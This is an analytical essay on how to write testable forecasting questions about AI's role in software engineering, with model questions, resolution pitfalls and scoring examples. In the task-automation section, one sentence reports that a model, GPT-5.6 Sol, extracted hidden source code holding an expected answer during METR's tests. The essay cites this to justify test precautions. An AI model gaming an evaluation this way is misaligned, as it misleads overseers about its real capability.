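It makes sense to ask about reports because outsiders can look them up, whereas they can't inspect a private company's repositories. Metaculus accepts both kinds of question but notes that question writers often don't make clear whether they want to track an organisation's statements or use them to approximate the truth. A forecaster who thinks a company is close to 98% but unlikely to publish a figure needs to know which the writer intended.

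The word "reports" also doesn't specify who can speak for the company. In January 2026, before the question's deadline, engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic said that AI wrote 100% of their code, and Fortune covered their claims. An engineer's post about her own work is clearly not a report about all of her employer's code, but a chief executive's offhand remark in a podcast, or a product manager's claim on stage that the share is "effectively 100%", would be much harder to classify.

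A company can also deliberately make the statement that settles a forecast question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes an earnings call at which Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, mentioned that people had been betting on which words the company would use. He then read out five of them, including "Bitcoin" and "Web3", and later called this trolling. An executive could settle a bet about AI's code share just as easily, and would probably have a stronger motive if the company sold coding tools.

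### Grugett's small features

James Grugett, a co-founder of Manifold, wrote a much more practical question on the site, *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us*, and included a procedure for testing it. He would describe a change in about a paragraph, an agent would create a pull request, and he would leave only a few comments before merging it. This had to take less than 30 minutes and work "fairly reliably". He also linked to an attempt that had just failed, so traders could see what current agents couldn't do.

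On 4 July 2025, Grugett asked Claude Code to add a template for a new kind of agent to his own software. Claude Code succeeded, and he resolved the question YES. A trader objected that this sounded more like a snippet of code than a feature. Grugett conceded that one could argue for either answer, because it depended on what "small feature" meant.

The time limit had also caused trouble because the criteria didn't specify whether the clock kept running while nobody was working. Before the deadline, a Manifold employee posted a pull request that an agent had made in under ten minutes, but it contained an error that needed another instruction to fix. Another trader declared the attempt a failure once half an hour had passed. The employee replied that they had stopped paying attention.

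The employee expected to run the final test was also the largest holder of YES shares, so a trader who held NO asked for someone else to run it. Grugett, who had written the question, was the obvious choice, but he had left Manifold to found Codebuff, a company that makes a coding agent. He did not test his own product. But "for us" had meant Manifold's programmers when he wrote the question, and his final test seems to have used Codebuff's codebase.

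Still, this question worked better than the one about entry-level coders. Grugett's test was a single success, which can't show that agents work "regularly", but traders could also examine several public pull requests. One, which let moderators delete spam comments, changed nine files and about 200 lines, so it was hard to dismiss as a snippet. Both question writers used their own judgement in the end, but Grugett's critic could name the phrase he disagreed about and ask for better examples.

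### Settled on a technicality

More precise criteria reduce arguments about meaning, but they can produce an answer that almost nobody had in mind. *Best practices for question writing* calls such answers "spurious resolutions". One example is a question about whether an incident in the South China Sea would cause deaths. Someone asking this would be worried about military conflict, but the answer would also be YES if a warship accidentally ran over a fishing boat and killed someone.

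A question's wording can also fail by defining a term more narrowly than ordinary speech does. In January 2026, US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Polymarket, a site where people bet real money, had asked whether the US would invade and had defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". It resolved the question NO because the US didn't seem to be trying to hold territory. According to Astral Codex Ten, traders call someone who predicts well but loses on the small print a "rulescuck".

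The first figure a named source publishes may also be wrong. Kalshi, another betting site, had promised to settle a market on the size of the Oscars audience when a major news outlet published the figure. The New York Times printed a preliminary number within minutes of the ceremony and a higher one the next day, but Kalshi kept to the first. A question about code share could go wrong in the same way if a company announced a percentage and later corrected its method.

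Metaculus asked *When will programs write programs for us?* in 2016. The median forecast was November 2026, but Metaculus resolved the question as 7 July 2021. AI could write short programs by then, though it was still years away from doing most of the work the title suggests. The criteria were presumably much easier to meet than the title implies, so anyone who cites only the title and the date will make AI progress look far ahead of schedule.

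Odd requirements can have the reverse effect. The 2,000-line program had to combine several leading AI models, at least one of them less than 30 days old. A model might be able to write very long programs and still fail because its training data contained nothing about a system released three weeks earlier. This requirement is a reasonable test of whether a model can work with unfamiliar tools, but the 12% probability traders gave the question in December 2025 is weak evidence of whether AI could write an ordinary program of that length.

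Rewording a forecast to make it testable can turn it into a different forecast. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that AI in 2029 would not reliably write more than 10,000 lines of "bug-free" code from a plain-language description. In the Manifold question *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, vluzko softened the standard because they considered "bug-free" silly and untestable. The objection is fair, since even good engineers rarely write that much code without a bug. But a YES on Manifold wouldn't show that Marcus was wrong, because his version sets a much higher standard.

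### Sources that disappear or never arrive

Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues. Their expert wanted to annul three questions, all of which lacked usable data. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources didn't publish the figures required for the other two.

Questions about AI often depend on benchmarks, which researchers stop using once models do well or somebody finds serious faults. The original criteria for the *AI 2027* question listed SWE-bench as possible evidence, since a legitimate benchmark that AI hadn't mastered would count towards NO. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions, so an AI that could do every coding task might still fall short of a perfect score.

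A benchmark can also remain available after developers lose interest in it. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level coding problems* (2021) relies on APPS, a collection of programming problems from that year. The question was still open in July 2025, with a median forecast of April 2027. Two months later, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals. If developers no longer publish APPS scores, forecasters have to predict whether anyone will run the test, which has little to do with how good AI is at programming.

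Other questions relied on sources that didn't exist yet. Manifold's *Will an AI system be able to fully refactor a 10k+ line codebase*, about reorganising a large program, was to be resolved using future public benchmarks or, failing those, the consensus of online forums. One trader found this too vague to bet much on. Metaculus' *How many hours a week will coders report using GPT-X Codex type tools* (2021) depended on a Twitter poll that the economist Robin Hanson was supposed to hold in 2026. Forecasters had to estimate how much programmers would use AI, which of them would follow Hanson and answer his poll, and whether he would hold it.

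Metaculus also annulled a question by LordNPython (2023), *When will a free and public AI be able to write working programs* of 50,000 or more lines. It did so in June 2024, about a year after the question opened. The reason is unclear. Under its rules, Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question isn't, or when events have overturned one of the question's assumptions. The title alone has several possible weaknesses. "Free" might include a service with a daily limit, "working" might mean that the program starts or that it does everything the user asked for, and an AI could reach 50,000 lines by repeating itself.

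When a source becomes defunct or inadequate, Metaculus tries to find a functional equivalent unless the question's criteria forbid it. This is fairly easy when an unemployment figure moves to another website. But a replacement coding benchmark usually has different problems, so 80% may be much harder or easier to reach on it than on the original.

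## Resolvable versions of the four forecasts

A forecaster can avoid most of these failures by settling nine things before anyone makes a prediction. Amodei's March 2025 forecast settled about four.

| What to settle | What this means | Amodei's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Code share, task automation, outperformance or jobs | Code share |
| Unit | Lines, commits, requests, points or people | Not stated |
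| Population | Whose code, tasks or jobs | Not stated |
| Threshold | The number that separates YES from NO | 90% |
| Date | The period measured and the deadline for the result | Three to six months |
| Source | Who measures or publishes the answer | None |
| Human help | What people may do while AI works | Programmers still specify the app and its design |
| Missing-source rule | What happens if the source publishes nothing | None |
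| Probability | How likely the forecaster thinks a YES is | "I think" |

The missing-source rule can change a probability a lot. A trader on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* quoted a rough poll of about a dozen METR staff. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the 50% time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, provided METR still reported something comparable. But they put the chance that such a question would get a clear answer at only about 60%. The right forecast is therefore 68% if a missing figure cancels the question, and about 41% (0.6 × 68%) if it counts as NO.

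A question can also cover nearly every item and still be open to dispute. *AI-generated code will account for more than 30% of commits*, a prediction published with a probability of 70%, specifies the 50 most-starred GitHub repositories, a threshold of 30% and a deadline of 31 December 2026. It counts commits that one can "reasonably" attribute to AI assistance, based on mentions of AI tools in commit messages, automated detection, authors' own statements or similarities in style. These methods can give very different answers. Searches for labels found AI in about 4% of commits to critical packages in early 2026, while AI's share of American Python functions was already an estimated 29% at the end of 2024, based on a classifier.

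The question has other problems. A commit counts if it contains any AI code, although the title suggests a share of the code. The count runs from January 2024, so if each year had equally many commits and the share was 5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, the 2026 share would have to exceed 65% for a YES. "Independent researchers" are supposed to verify the result, but nobody has named them, and there is no rule for what happens if nobody verifies it. Many of the most-starred repositories are reading lists and tutorials rather than software. The author could fix the worst of these problems by counting only commits from 2026 that carry one of a fixed list of labels, and by calling the result "labelled commits".

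### Code share

This model question is about what a company reports:

> Will Anthropic report, by 30 September 2027, that AI wrote at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's production codebase between 1 January and 31 March 2027? The figure must appear in an official document that explains how Anthropic counted. If Anthropic gives a range, the lower end must be at least 90%. Lines written by AI count however much people directed or reviewed the work. If Anthropic publishes no such figure, the answer is NO.

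Naming one company and one quarter prevents anyone from choosing the teams or months after seeing the results. Counting only merged code excludes throwaway scripts. The threshold is Amodei's, and it is far enough above Anthropic's figure of "more than 80%" for May 2026 that the answer is in some doubt. The clause about official documents follows a suggestion by Greenblatt, who wrote for Redwood Research that he believes precise claims in Anthropic's system cards because more mechanisms there prevent falsehoods. A remark on a podcast wouldn't count. A missing figure means NO because the question is only about whether Anthropic reports one.

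The true share needs its own question:

> Will an outside auditor find that AI wrote at least 90% of those lines? The auditor draws 1,000 lines at random and uses Anthropic's records to credit each one to the human or AI that last changed it before the merge. Copied libraries, the output of rule-based tools, and code from teams that make training data for models don't count. A line without a record counts as human-written. If no auditor publishes a result by 31 December 2027, the question is void.

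The audit needs the company's own records because a classifier like the one Daniotti and colleagues trained makes too many mistakes to judge single lines. It leaves out the teams that make training data, following Greenblatt's way of counting. It counts unrecorded lines as human, so the result is a minimum for Claude's share, and a forecaster has to guess how good the records are as well as how much Claude writes.

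Chance could also affect the result a little. In a sample of 1,000 lines, the 95% margin of error around a share of 90% is about 1.9 percentage points. If the true share were 91%, the auditor would have roughly a one in eight chance of finding less than 90%. A larger sample would cost more but reduce this risk.

The two questions can easily have different answers. Anthropic might report 92% after crediting Claude with lines that engineers later rewrote, and the auditor might find 85%.

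### Task automation

> Testers draw 200 requests at random from all those closed by a merged change between 1 January and 31 March 2027 in the public repositories of Django, scikit-learn, pytest, Matplotlib and Sphinx. A coding agent that was on public sale before 1 January 2027 gets one attempt at each request, starting from the repository as it stood before anyone worked on that request. The agent has no internet access and receives no messages after it starts. Two maintainers who had no part in the request then review the agent's change and the merged one, without knowing who or what wrote either. Will the maintainers accept at least 90% as many agent changes as merged changes, according to results published by 31 December 2027? The question is void if they review fewer than 150 requests.

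The random draw stops testers from picking requests that suit the agent. The agent has to be older than the requests because otherwise it might have seen the solutions in training, and it has no internet access because the solutions will be online by the time of the test. These precautions are reasonable because GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code containing an expected answer in METR's tests.

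The condition "nobody sends it a message" rules out even a one-word approval. This is stricter than the conditions of ordinary work, so a second question could allow two rounds of comments. The difference between the answers would show how much the agent depends on comments.

Maintainers judge the work because automated tests apply a different standard. According to a reader's comment on a post by AI Futures Project, METR's study of maintainers found that the implied time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 50 minutes when an automated grader judged its work, but about 8 minutes when maintainers did. The threshold is relative because maintainers also reject some changes written by people. If they accept 68% of the changes that the projects had merged, as in METR's study, the agent needs an acceptance rate of about 61%.

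The question counts a five-minute fix and a two-week redesign equally, so the testers should also publish the acceptance rate for requests that would take a person more than, say, four hours. The sample also includes only completed requests. It leaves out those that have sat open for years because nobody can agree on what to do, and people may well matter most for those. A YES would therefore mean that agents can handle the completed requests of five open-source projects, which is a lot, but less than "all of what engineers do".

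### Outperformance

> Will an AI system outscore every human contestant in the algorithm division of AtCoder's World Tour Finals in 2027? The system must work within the same hours and submission limits as the contestants, use no more than $1,000 of computing at public rental prices, and get no human help once it has the problems. AtCoder must confirm the score, and an independent observer must confirm the cost. The question is void if AtCoder holds no such final or no system enters on these terms.

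OpenAI's system already won this division in 2026, so the question would be too easy without a budget limit. Nvidia's system at the IOI had up to 760 chips for ten hours, or at most 7,600 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost up to $22,800, nearly 23 times the limit. The cost has to be based on chip rental prices because an unreleased model has no price of its own.

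A contest can't show whether AI beats the best engineers at engineering, but the sampled requests can help:

> On the same 200 requests, will maintainers prefer the agent's change to a leading engineer's in more than half of the comparisons? Each engineer is one of the ten people with the most merged changes in the request's project during 2026 and must not have worked on the request before. The agent and the engineer each get up to eight hours and the same copy of the repository. The engineer works without AI, and the agent's computing may cost no more than the engineer's fee. A tie counts as half a win for each. If fewer than 150 comparisons are complete by 31 December 2027, the question is void.

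At $100 an hour, the engineers for this version could cost $160,000, which helps explain why people ask about contests instead. Recruiting them might be a bigger obstacle than the cost, since many developers in METR's second trial no longer wanted to work without AI.

Both questions cover only specific tasks within the job, and their writers have to keep that scope after the questions open. Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* (2025) began with coding tasks but ended with replacing developers in all their technical work.

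### Jobs and their cause

> Will the average number of software developers and computer programmers employed in the United States be at least 10% lower in 2028 than in 2024, according to the annual figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics first publishes from its household survey? If the Bureau changes its categories, its own conversion between the old and new categories applies. If it publishes no usable figure by 30 June 2029, the question is void.

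Counting developers and programmers together stops employers from changing the answer by moving people from one title to the other. New titles could still distort the count, especially if Cherny is right and everyone becomes a "builder". The threshold is 10% because the figures come from a sample, so a fall of 1% or 2% might be due to chance. The year is 2028, later than in the other questions, because firms seem to shrink mostly by not hiring, which takes time. The question sets no condition on how much of the work AI does or how much human help it gets, because it is only about the number of people employed.

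A forecast should also be resolved using just one source. A jobs question on *Prediction Tracker* resolves YES if US figures, Eurostat "or a credible global estimate" show more software developers in 2030 than in 2025. Under a literal reading, a 1% rise in Europe would be enough even if American employment had fallen by a fifth.

A headcount can't settle whether AI caused the change. According to The Decoder, programming-heavy jobs in the US were growing by just under 5% a year before ChatGPT. If they would have kept growing by 5% a year from 2024 to 2028, there would be 1.05⁴ = 1.22 times as many by the end. A flat headcount, which means a clear NO on the question above, would then be 18% below that trend. But the trend isn't a reliable guide to what would have happened without AI, since interest rates also rose at about that time. So the cause needs a question of its own:

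> In the first half of 2029, fifteen labour economists, named before this question opens, each publish an estimate of how many software developers and programmers US employers would have had in 2028 without the AI systems released since November 2022. Will the actual number for 2028 be at least 10% below the median estimate? If fewer than ten economists publish an estimate, the question is void.

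The panel's answer measures what the economists think, and they could all be wrong, but it is still better than letting everyone pick a favourite study afterwards. *Long list of AI questions* similarly uses a "resolution council", whose best estimate decides questions such as when AI will have generated the designs behind 15% of US patents. The panel should consist of people who study the subject, because a poll of workers measures something different. Metaculus' *What percentage of developers will agree with the statement that AI will* (2025), for example, covered only developers' beliefs about whether AI will fully replace them, and four people forecast it.

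Some definitions seem to be about jobs but depend on a hypothetical choice. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) counts an AI as an automated coder if the leading AI company would sooner dismiss all its programmers than give up using AI to write code. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The definition is clever because it compares AI and engineers by their total value. But no company has to make this choice, so outsiders could only ask its leaders or guess. A company might also prefer to keep the AI and still lose a great deal by losing its engineers. The definition is fine for a model of AI progress, but people who bet on it would disagree about whether it had been met.

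### How the answers can combine

There are 16 ways to answer the audited code-share question, the task question, the contest question and the headcount question. These eight seem the most instructive:

| Code share | Tasks | Contest | Jobs fall 10% | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | No | AI writes nearly all of Anthropic's code and wins puzzles on a budget, but ordinary requests still need people |
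| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Agents can work alone, but employers want more software, have other work for engineers or are slow to adopt AI |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | What large-scale job replacement would look like, though a recession could look the same |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Engineers may be so much faster that firms need fewer, or something else has cut jobs |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | AI is good enough for ordinary work without beating the best contestants cheaply |
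| No | Yes | Yes | No | Agents could do more than Anthropic lets them do, or its code is harder than open-source code |
| No | No | Yes | No | Skill at puzzles has not carried over far enough |
| No | No | No | Yes | AI is probably not the main reason for the lost jobs |

In the table, code shares of 89% and 20% both count as NO, so forecasters should see the number as well as the verdict. The columns also describe different populations, and Anthropic's codebase could change years before the average American employer's.

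The question on cause matters most in the rows where jobs fall, but a flat headcount can hide job replacement too.

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) recommends combining scenarios like these with probabilities. You can't get the probability of a row by multiplying the separate forecasts, because the answers are related. Someone who gives code share an 80% chance and task automation a 30% chance could consistently give both together anything from 10% to 30%. Multiplication gives 24%, which is right only if knowing one answer wouldn't change the probability of the other. It almost certainly would, since the same models write Anthropic's code and would take the test.

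### Do precise questions miss the point?

One can object that precise criteria merely replace the questions people care about with easier ones. People want to know whether to study computer science, or whether they will still have a job in five years, and few of them care about the share of merged code at Anthropic that AI wrote.

In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) accepts a trade-off between rigour and relevance. He compares the problem to the drunkard who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights* gives a business example in which "market conditions" are too vague to forecast, but the average US tariff on Chinese imports on a particular day may be too narrow to help anyone run a company.

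Tetlock's answer is to ask several small questions that each bear on the large one. To learn whether China is becoming more aggressive, he would ask about clashes around disputed islands, fishing rights, drone sales and defence spending. At the same event, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that such events might not form a larger pattern, since each could have its own local cause. Tetlock agreed that they wouldn't necessarily prove anything, but thought they could still shift a debate toward one side.

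That modest claim seems right for programming too. If all four model questions resolve YES, a student has good reason to worry about a career in software, even though none of the questions is about an individual student's prospects.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends indicators that are closely related to the long-run outcome but not to each other. By that standard, adding the ICPC and the IOI to a cluster that includes the AtCoder question would add little, because a system that wins one will probably win the others. A question about job advertisements for junior engineers would add more.

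Karger and colleagues also propose an "evidence ratio" for judging whether a question is worth asking:

evidence ratio = gap between the average forecasts if the answer is YES and if it is NO ÷ typical disagreement among forecasters

(Disagreement is the standard deviation of the forecasts, averaged over the two cases, plus a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose forecasters are asked for the chance that developer jobs fall by 10%. Their average forecast is 40% if agents pass the test on sampled requests and 15% if they don't, with a standard deviation of 10 points in both cases. The ratio is 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5. If the AtCoder result moves their average only from 20% to 25%, with the same disagreement, its ratio is 0.5. These numbers are invented, but most people who have read about both would probably agree that the test on requests is more useful for predicting jobs.

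Even Karger and colleagues confused two of the four quantities when they wrote about programming. One of their example questions is whether AI will be "strong at software engineering" by 2030, but they define this as scoring over 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, so the question is really about test scores. It comes from a sketch meant to illustrate their method, written in early 2022, when the difference must have seemed less pressing. The example shows how easily people substitute one quantity for another when they need a number.

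In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether careful work produces more informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records of accurate prediction, about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

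This gives the reply to the objection only moderate support. Eight people is a small group, they made some of their forecasts in less than a minute, and McCaslin and colleagues describe the process as very labour-intensive. More importantly, "informative" here means that forecasters *expect* an answer to change their minds. Nobody can know until the questions resolve whether it will, or whether they will be more accurate as a result.

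Tetlock proposes a more ambitious contest that would suit this debate well. Two opposing camps each write ten or twenty questions that they think they can answer better than the other side, and whoever does better on both sets wins. He says such contests are rare because famous commentators have little to gain from them, since their fans already expect them to win.

### Scoring two forecasters

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which for a single question is

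score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for YES and 0 for NO, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Some people add up the scores for both outcomes, which doubles every number.)

Suppose Ada gives the audited code-share question a 90% chance and Ben gives it 60%. Both give a 10% fall in jobs a 10% chance. The code-share question then resolves YES and the jobs question resolves NO.

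| | Code share (YES) | Jobs (NO) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ben | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | 0.085 |

Ada wins only because of her forecast about code share. Her win is no reason to prefer her views on jobs, because Ben's were the same. If a reporter had mistaken her 90% for a forecast about jobs, it would have scored 0.81, and she would have looked like a terrible forecaster. If the code share had turned out below 90%, Ada would have scored 0.81 on that question and Ben 0.36.

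The Brier score rewards people for giving their real probability. If Ada believes 70%, she can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Outside a tournament, the incentives can be different. In the discussion with Tetlock, the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that somebody who says 95% and is right does fine, but somebody who says 100% and is right becomes the person everyone goes to. Chief executives speaking on stage face a similar temptation to overstate their certainty.

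Two questions are far too few to rank anyone. It takes many to measure calibration, which is whether events Ada calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough either. Tetlock explains that a forecaster who only ever says 60% or 40% can be perfectly calibrated and still tell you almost nothing.

### What expert panels already ask

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the study by McCaslin and colleagues, regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters in a project known as LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies predict. Several of LEAP's questions are close to the four kinds of forecast discussed here.

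In late 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The experts were too cautious, but a reader pointed out that the set had just 15 problems, so 33% means solving five, and each additional problem adds almost 7 points. By solving two or three more problems, a model can therefore make the progress that the experts expected to take several years.

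The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, also reports the panel's forecasts for longer tasks. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, all three groups expected an 80% time horizon of 3 to 4 hours. These questions have a unit, a threshold and a source, and they come closer to measuring task automation than any contest does. But they have the same problems as METR's measure, including how to score a model that cheats and whether METR will keep publishing the measure.

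On jobs, the panel forecast the share of new hires at the 15 top technology companies with no more than a year of experience. That share was 15% in 2019 and 2023 and is now about 7%. The median expert expects it to stay near 7% until 2040, while superforecasters expect 10% by then. Some respondents gave AI as the reason and others the economy, so people who agree on the share can disagree about whether AI is replacing jobs. As with Lambert and Schindler's data, a steady share doesn't rule out a large fall in the number of junior hires.

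LEAP's broadest question is the least useful for forecasts about programming. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes its "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and independently develops cures for cancer. The scenario combines all of these, so a forecaster who is certain about the software engineering but doubtful about the novels cannot express that difference.

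The answers are also easy to misread. The average expert thought that 23% of the panel would eventually choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to reality. The institute's report at first presented the 23% as a plain probability, which is a very different claim, and changed the wording after readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). If every expert were sure that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest something slower, the average answer would be 23%, but every expert would see almost no chance of a majority choosing "rapid". The institute could get a clearer forecast about coding by asking about the software engineers separately, with a named set of tasks and a rule for deciding who wins.
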